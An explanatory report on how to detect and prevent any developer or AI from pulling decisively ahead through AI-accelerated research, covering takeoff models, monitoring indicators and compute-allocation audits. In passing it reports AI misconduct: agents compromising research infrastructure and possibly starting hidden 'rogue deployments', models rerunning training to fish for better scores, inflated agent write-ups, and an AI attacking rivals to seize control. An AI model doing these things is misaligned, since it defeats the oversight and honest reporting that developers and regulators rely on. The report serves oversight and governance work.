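# What it would take to stop any one AI from pulling decisively ahead of the others

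## How one AI could pull decisively ahead of the others

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, compete to build the most capable AI systems, and so far their systems have stayed fairly close in capability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States stopped development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The gap between developers may widen. AI companies already use their systems for part of their own research, and if each better AI speeds up the work on its successor, the leading developer could improve faster than the others. In time it might become too strong for the rest of the world to resist. To prevent this, other parties would have to notice the acceleration, know where the computing hardware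 is, see what each developer does with it, and step in while they could still stop the leader.

The end point of such a race is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other sources of power that is large enough for complete domination of the world. An AI with this advantage could impose its will on all others combined, though it might choose not to.

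It is hard to judge how large a lead would be enough, even in past cases. In an online reading group's discussion of the concept, *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one participant suggested that the United States had come close to such an advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside it would have found that hard.

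The actor that pulls ahead might be a state, a company, or an AI acting without anyone's permission. The mathematics of acceleration is much the same whether a developer uses its AI for research or an AI improves itself, but what outsiders could do about it differs. A government can send officials to a company's offices, but it has no such place to send them if an AI has escaped its developer's control, though the AI still needs hardware to run on.

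### Compute, training, inference and weights

A modern AI model consists of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an answer. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its answers. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, without changing the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training.

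Both activities need compute, which means specialised chips and time on them. Chips differ in power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations they take. Training compute strongly affects how capable a model is, while inference compute limits how many copies of it can work at the same time. AI research also uses compute for experiments, in which researchers train trial models to test ideas.

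### When AI research feeds on itself

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop improves AI far faster than people alone could. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes the classic version as a software loop in which AI designs better algorithms and training methods, and these produce an AI that is better at designing them.

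Such a loop does not have to accelerate, because ideas get harder to find. Some improvements, such as removing duplicated text from the training data or correcting the balance between model size and amount of data, can be made only once. Each further gain takes more work than the last, so the loop accelerates only if the supply of AI labour grows faster than the work needed for the next gain.

In 2025 Eth and Davidson, in work for the research organisation Forethought, expressed this contest as a single number: how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Call the number *r*, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles the research done each month. Doubling cumulative effort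 means doing as much research again as everyone has done so far, and the next doubling takes twice as much work as that. If *r* is above 1, the AI workforce has more than doubled in the meantime, and it finishes the larger job sooner. If *r* is below 1, the workforce has grown too little and each step takes longer. Starting from a first doubling of software efficiency that takes a year, the times work out as follows:

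| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

At *r* = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about three and a half years. In reality, limits on how efficient software can become would end the process earlier.

The calculation treats AI research as one kind of work, in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output from each unit of inference compute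 on those tasks. Each has its own rate of return, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1:

- efficiency return = λη / β
- capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

In these formulas, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how little parallel researchers duplicate one another's work (λ = 1 means no duplication). η and μ measure how strongly better technology raises efficiency and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, respectively. σ measures how easily output on one research task can make up for a lack of output on another.

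Progress in capability and progress in efficiency each stall without the other. If AI can do only half of the research tasks, people remain the bottleneck on the other half. With the value of σ that Tadepalli uses (0.61), even unlimited AI labour would raise total research output to only about six times what the human staff could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is around 370 times. Progress also stalls if AI can do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, because a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more and more tasks.

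Data on recent AI progress give an estimated capability return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and an efficiency return of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, and published estimates disagree more about how fast efficiency improves than about any other input, by a factor of about ten. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The 49% therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about the speed of efficiency progress, on which developers hold the best data.

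### Whether limited compute would stop it

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which is the basis of the best-known objection to a software explosion. Machine learning is an empirical field, so a million AI researchers with good ideas would still have to wait for the same chips to test them. As the easy ideas run out, each new one takes more testing.

Economists have a standard formula for this kind of bottleneck, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research. Let *K* be compute, *L* the amount of research labour and *Y* the pace of progress, all equal to 1 today. The formula is *Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ measures how well labour can replace compute. When ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, no amount of extra labour can raise the pace above 2^(−1/ρ). The research group Epoch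 AI pointed to an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, progress on the same chips could be at most about six times faster than today. At −0.2 the limit is 32 times, and at −0.1 it is about 1,000.

Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that economic estimates from factories are a good guide to AI research. The estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, not much cleverer ones. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. The last argument is the strongest because it rests on evidence from AI itself. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than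 the world's supply of compute, which left room for fewer experiments close to that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This counts against the objection that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter and that their number stays fixed.

Forethought's best guess is that ρ, which measures how easily labour can substitute for compute, lies between −0.2 and 0. At those values, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion but could well stop the later ones. Forethought puts the chance of a hundred-thousand-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10–40%. Data from AI companies do not settle how much limited compute would slow progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, reports that labour and compute look like strong substitutes in a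 baseline model, but like strong complements once the model accounts for the growing demands of frontier-scale experiments. If they are strong complements, extra AI researchers would achieve little without extra chips.

The second result would be good news for anyone who wants to prevent a runaway. A project that needs many more chips has to buy, house and power them, and outsiders can see much of that. Outsiders would see less if the project could accelerate on the chips it already owns.

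### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose one project is three months ahead of its only serious rival, and both are progressing at the ordinary pace. The leader then reaches the point at which its AI speeds up research, and begins to progress ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point three months later, the capability gap has grown from 3 months of ordinary progress to 30. If the rival then speeds up just as much, it reaches each later level of capability three months after the leader did, so the lead in calendar time is unchanged.

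The lead could also disappear if both projects reach the same limit, either because compute is limited or because the software cannot get much better. The rival would then catch up three months after the leader stops improving. This head start gives the leader a short period of great superiority. Three things could make that superiority last.

More compute is one way for an AI to widen its lead. Suppose the leader speeds up its progress tenfold, while a rival with fewer chips starts accelerating three months later and manages only a fivefold speed-up. A year after the rival's acceleration began, the leader has made 150 months of ordinary progress since its own take-off, and the rival has made 60. The leader passed the 60-month mark nine months earlier, so its calendar lead has tripled from three months to nine, and it keeps growing.

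Secret discoveries can also give one AI a lead, though they lose value faster than one might expect. A stock of discoveries that gives a three-month lead at the ordinary pace gives a lead of only about nine days when everyone moves ten times faster. To stay three months ahead, the leader has to add to the stock ten times as fast as before, which it can do only if it makes a large share of the discoveries itself. If nine tenths of what it uses comes from published work, its rivals speed up too and its lead shrinks in calendar time. Theft can also limit a lead. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if a rival that is behind can still steal model weights deep into an intelligence explosion, a large lead may never open up. Delaney adds that a country with fewer chips might fail to compete even with the same models.

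The leader could also act against its rivals while it is ahead. It might break into their systems to slow their research, and use the time gained to build first an economic advantage and then a military one. This may be the most important route, because a head start is temporary by default.

### One dominant AI or several

People who expect a single winner often argue from military history, but they make the weak assumption that a lead will survive when technology speeds up. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade, and a great power with the weapons of 1940 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, and technology starts to move ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough in future. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and they might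 keep them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. But no country in the industrial era stayed thirty years ahead of all the others, and the arithmetic of published and private discoveries suggests that keeping a lead of a given number of months or years gets harder as the general pace rises.

In a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn the dispute into a question of timing. Their subject is AI that acts on its own. The first such AI has a motive to disable every potential competitor before one can stop it, and the second has a motive to prepare a defence. Let the lag be the time by which the second AI trails the first. One AI wins if

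attack time < lag + defence time,

where attack and defence time cover both planning and execution. With a lag of 90 days, an attack that takes 60 days succeeds however quick the defence is. An attack that takes 120 days fails against a defender that needs less than 30. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume an average lag of 60 days, attacks that take 6 and defences that take 3, a single winner is almost certain. With an average lag of 15 days and attacks that take 30, the probability falls to about 0.3%.

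These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The limited evidence on attack and defence comes mostly from cybersecurity. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attack succeeds. If both can find nearly all the flaws, the defender can repair them and the attack fails. Heavy investment in defence before any AI takes off would therefore make several survivors more likely. The model also assumes that an attack permanently disables everyone who is unprepared, which is a strong assumption for states with nuclear weapons. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence (an AI far beyond people at every important task) could find and disable a whole arsenal, since command systems can run without any outside connection and dozens of surviving warheads would be enough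 for retaliation.

The case for several AIs staying level rests on the speed of change and the size of the rest of the world. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual rise from human-level AI to something far stronger, gives competitors time to catch up, and that a commercial developer would probably license out copies in the meantime. A project that shares nothing also forgoes the revenue and the access to other people's inventions that trade brings. In the 2014 reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if its productivity rose a thousandfold. Leading developers now spend far more than that, so they would need a smaller multiple, but they would still have to grow a great deal in a short time. Christiano accepted that a very fast change in capability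 could give one party a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Both camps would expect one winner if the change is quick compared with the lag and rivals fail to prepare, and several survivors if it is slow and visible. They disagree about which case is more likely, and the second depends at least partly on policy.

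Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several AIs would be better for people than one. If each new AI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives humanity a one-in-ten chance of a winner that shares its values, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would be on humanity's side. They concede that long conflicts between AIs could make people collateral damage. The argument also assumes that the AIs' values vary independently, but systems trained in similar ways might all go wrong in the same way.

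### The response window

Whether others can prevent a decisive advantage depends on how their speed compares with the leader's. The response window is the time between the first detectable sign of a runaway and the point at which others can no longer stop it. Prevention requires that

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < response window.

Detection time runs from when a sign first exists until somebody recognises it. Decision time is how long it takes to agree on what the sign means and what to do about it. Action time runs from the order until it takes effect, for instance until a data centre has shut down.

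Suppose the leader in the three-month example becomes unstoppable once it is 24 months of ordinary progress ahead. While the rival still moves at the ordinary pace, the gap grows by nine months every month, so the leader reaches that point in about ten weeks. Even if the acceleration is visible from its first day, outsiders who need four weeks to notice it, four to agree and four to act will be two weeks late. If the critical gap were 36 months, the leader could not reach it through the head start alone, because the gap stops growing at 30.

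Estimates of the real window differ for several reasons, the most obvious being the speed of the explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that such an explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into one. These figures are not directly comparable with Tadepalli's 49%, which is for any self-sustaining acceleration, or with Forethought's 10–40%, which is for one very large gain within a year.

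The start of the window is uncertain too. Delaney expects a takeoff over months to years, slow enough for a rival state to notice as automated research scales up. A sudden breakthrough would remove much of that warning. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a precedent. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress in one step.

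People disagree about when it becomes too late to stop the leader. Those who believe that nuclear weapons would still deter a superintelligence place that point late, perhaps after the end of the intelligence explosion, while those who expect AI to invent new kinds of weapons quickly place it early. It also matters whether the leader is a company that its own government can shut down, a state that only other states can restrain, or an AI with copies in places nobody knows about.

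### Two detailed proposals

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends the plan rather than predicting it, and describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an outline by one of its contributors, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side can audit. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. Companies keep training AI under a capability limit that rises for both countries at the same time, and in the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most gifted people. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing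 chips, and that a secret state project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If that is right, there would be years to respond to such a project. Against AIs that might act on their own, the plan relies on guarded data centres and on monitoring by AIs from other companies and countries.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would halt AI progress, possibly for decades, instead of pacing it. It is mainly meant to prevent AI from escaping human control, whoever builds it. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit some 2025 models already exceeded, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need its approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. The draft would also ban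 some AI research. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year, so without this ban, ever smaller groups of chips would become dangerous. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate. The draft would keep existing chips so that people can go on using current AI, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that openly broke the agreement might then build a superintelligence before others could stop it. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more to build one.

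## Noticing that an AI is speeding up its own development

The time to respond starts when the first signs of a runaway appear inside the company. Researchers hand more of their work to AI and find better algorithms sooner. The company then trains better models, which it may use internally for months before selling them. Outsiders who wait for the product learn of the acceleration only after all of this has happened. The signals in the table apply to a developer that uses its AI for research. An AI acting on its own would leave other traces, mainly computing work that nobody in the company can account for.

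| Signal | Who can see it today | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending per researcher | The company, and others if it publishes | First, as staff take up the tools |
| Share of research tasks AI completes unaided | The company; outside testers for released models | Early, before research as a whole speeds up |
| Share of compute spent on research | The company | Early, if it moves chips from customers to research; perhaps never |
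| Rate of algorithmic progress | The company; outsiders can estimate it from published methods | When the extra research starts to pay off |
| Pretraining loss | The company; OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs | When a new base model finishes its first stage of training |
| Gap between internal and released models | The company and the evaluators it lets in | Late, when the stronger model already exists |

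### What researchers hand over to AI

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs over many steps. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The company's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the figure at $2,400 for October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. Before June, OpenAI's agents worked less than its people did. In August, they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person worked.

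Spending on AI agents rises early in a speedup because researchers can start using agents immediately, but it measures only an input to research. It also rises when agents waste effort, or when a company has spare chips and lets its staff use them freely.

The share of tasks that agents finish is a measure closer to actual research. OpenAI has an AI classifier judge whether agents did what researchers asked, and groups the tasks by how long a person would need. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the months before September.

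An average like this can overstate or understate how much agents have improved. Researchers choose what to delegate, so the success rate may rise because they have learned what agents are good at, or fall because they have begun to hand over harder work. The average also mixes routine tasks with those that delay everything else. In Tadepalli's model, people remain the bottleneck on whatever AI cannot do, so the categories where AI is weakest are better evidence of a coming explosion than those where it is strongest. A fixed list of tasks would make these weak categories easier to track. Epoch AI has drawn up a first version, with over sixty tasks in six categories, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by this list, high-level planning was still a minimal part of that output.

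Counts of code and experiments are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In a discussion of work by Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, one participant described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Surveying staff is not much better. Anthropic used a survey to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research, but METR (2026) concluded that the survey was weak evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had also found that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR asked Anthropic for indicators that would change earlier.

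### Tests that outsiders can run

Outsiders can give a released model a research problem and see how far it gets. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

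Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, and 15% once Epoch AI accounted for its technique slowing down training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models also failed to match the human method, even though their training data probably included the paper describing it.

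The test covers one technique and only models that were already public, so it lags behind whatever a company has in its laboratory. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* raises the wider problem that most research benchmarks consist of narrow tasks with answers a program can check. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. The agents' write-ups were also inflated, so a company that counted discoveries by what its agents reported would overestimate how fast its research was going.

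AI can speed up research a great deal without doing all of it. METR criticized Anthropic's February argument for overlooking this, and by autumn the company's own figures had made the point hard to ignore.

### The doubling at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI research done by AI is a plausible cause. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated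 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR had by then spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and reading internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not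 explain it. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

A doubling in the rate of progress implies a much larger change in the research behind it. Suppose that capability grows at a rate *c* + *s*, where *c* comes from more training compute and *s* from better software. If *c* stays the same, doubling the total means multiplying *s* by 2 + *c*/*s*, which is 3 when the two contribute equally. Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Software progress in turn needs both researchers and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and the compute is fixed, research labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as the work speeds up, and Cotra roughly estimates that the increase in labour needed today is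 about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. If this is right, someone who watches only benchmark scores will see a modest acceleration when the work inside the company has already changed drastically.

The cause of the bend is in dispute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI doing research. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so their doubling might be the same one-off gain arriving later. Epoch AI likewise found that progress on three of four public capability measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. METR accepts that other factors probably contributed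 in late 2025, but disagrees about what has kept the pace up since.

The public cannot settle this, because Anthropic used its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR also needed eleven weeks just to gather its evidence, while the whole response window in the earlier example of a leader progressing ten times faster was about ten weeks. An inquiry that starts from nothing each time would be too late for a fast runaway, so somebody would have to monitor the indicators continuously.

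### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of pieces in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is *e*^loss, the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations.

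In November OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

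The steep line may reflect self-improvement, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests another explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. In that case, the line would flatten once the company had used up the backlog. The next few base models should help distinguish the two explanations, though a real runaway would be well under way by then. The measurement is also in some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces during the period, which might distort the earlier points.

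Loss can also fail to show an acceleration at all. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but had nearly the same loss, because OpenAI made most of its progress in that time through later stages of training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among reasoning models with published weights, those with the same loss still improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Conversely, in 2026 OpenAI's loss broke its trend but the capability indices did not. To explain this gap, METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026, in Swedish).

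OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to use loss to set shared limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admits that publishing loss shows competitors where the company stands, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic responded in December by publishing its own loss curve. In the accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Companies also use different data and split text differently, so their scores are hard to compare. This matters less for noticing an acceleration, since each company's scores can be compared with its own earlier ones.

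### Algorithmic progress and unreleased models

The rate of algorithmic progress would be the most direct measure of a software explosion, but companies publish little about it, so outsiders have to estimate it from public methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, software became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year, which is slower than the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite. But the largest of these runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the limit in the MIRI draft agreement, and the study could not test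 secret methods.

Such estimates can be unreliable because some algorithms help large models more than small ones. In a hypothetical example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that quickly adds chips would gain more from the same design, and so would seem to be inventing faster than it is. Davidson expects the distortion to be small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do, and asks them to publish the data.

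The gap between internal and released models shows how much of the acceleration is still out of public view. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model that is clearly ahead of anything the company sells. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Such access depends on each company's consent. The gap is also an ambiguous measure of acceleration, because it widens when a company holds a model back for safety tests, even if research has not sped up. And if a company always waits three months before release, doubling its pace doubles the capability gap but leaves the time gap unchanged.

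People without any access can still watch benchmarks, revenue and the price of compute. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute should become more expensive if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, because each chip then does more valuable work. But prices also rise when demand grows for other reasons, so a price increase is supporting evidence at best.

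### Disclosing what the chips are doing

People outside the companies know least about the remaining signal in the table, the share of compute that goes to research. During METR's stay at Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would make such checks routine through verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute.

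The company first logs every workload on its chips: how many chip-hours it took, on which type of chip, who started it, and which model or data it used. For research jobs the log also records which AI agent started the job and which further jobs and agents it started in turn. The company then converts all chip-hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, estimates how many chips stood idle, and sorts the rest into capabilities research and other work, using AI classifiers and human reviewers. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from research:

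| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The log could also help reveal an AI acting on its own. METR concluded in its first report on frontier risks that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. A training job that no person ordered should stand out in a complete log. This works only while the AI cannot alter the log, and OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised part of its research infrastructure. The developer's log also doesn't cover an AI that has moved to somebody else's chips.

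Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a dishonest company can either mislead the auditor about how it uses the visible chips or do the forbidden work on chips the auditor cannot see. Larsen and Dean worry most about research on outside compute and capabilities research under another name, because neither requires an outright lie. A company might use its publicly sold model, or a competitor's, to do research and then bring the results back into its laboratory. Some customers also have contracts under which the company keeps no record of their conversations, so an auditor would have no transcripts to read.

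No definition fully settles the dispute over names. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, and admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. A project that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably would probably count, even if a safety team ran it. This broad rule discourages some safety research, but a narrow one would let each company decide how much of its work is really about safety.

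To catch mislabelled work, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects not labelled as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute went to capabilities research, all 30 draws would miss it about 4% of the time (0.9^30). If the share were 2%, a single sample would miss it 55% of the time, but six fortnightly samples would all miss it less than 3% of the time. These odds assume that the auditor can recognise capabilities research from its description, which careful wording could prevent.

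Larsen and Dean do not think the basic procedure could verify a slowdown, since a company under pressure would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that with additional auditing measures, the error could stay at about 6%. Nobody has built such a system, and technical proof of what a chip ran would make the estimate easier to believe. An error of that size is tolerable for noticing a runaway, because a jump in research compute from 20% to 60% would be obvious, but it matters more when the figure is used to enforce a limit.

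### A cap on research compute

Larsen and Dean want companies to limit capabilities research to 15% of their compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They consider a year too short to make AI safe, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

For a company like the one in the example, the cap would cut research compute by a factor of more than four. Because the cap is a share of the company's compute rather than a fixed amount, a company that doubled its stock of chips every year would be back to its old level of research compute in a little over two years. An error of 6% of all compute would let a company at the 15% limit use 21% for research, two fifths more than the rules allow.

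A cap would do less to narrow the gap between rivals. If everyone complies, a company with three times as many chips as its nearest competitor still has three times the research compute. If only the leader complies, it may lose its lead, since a rival with a quarter of the leader's chips that uses 66% of them for capabilities would have slightly more research compute than a leader that uses 15%. This is the main reason to want verification, because a company that can prove its restraint gives its competitors less reason to race.

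The cap also has to cover all capabilities research, including work on smaller models. In August OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model, and the following week the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Work on other models increased, offsetting about 85% of the decline. Limiting only large training runs has a related weakness, which Lifland calls a software overhang. Researchers keep finding better algorithms while they wait, and progress comes in a burst when the training run goes ahead.

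### What companies have to report now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to requiring reports on internal use. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law does not require developers to report how much research AI systems do, how fast algorithms improve or how they allocate compute, so a company could comply and reveal none of the signals in the table.

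Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report on a model's risks before putting it on the market. The AI Act, which underlies the code, mainly covers models on the European market, and a model that a company uses only internally can fall outside it. A developer that kept its best model for its own research might therefore have little to report in Europe until it decided to sell the model.

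Larsen and Dean suggest that companies put compute disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks for now and move them as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. Anthropic has already used such a channel to warn investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The warning appeared in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public.

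## Keeping track of the chips

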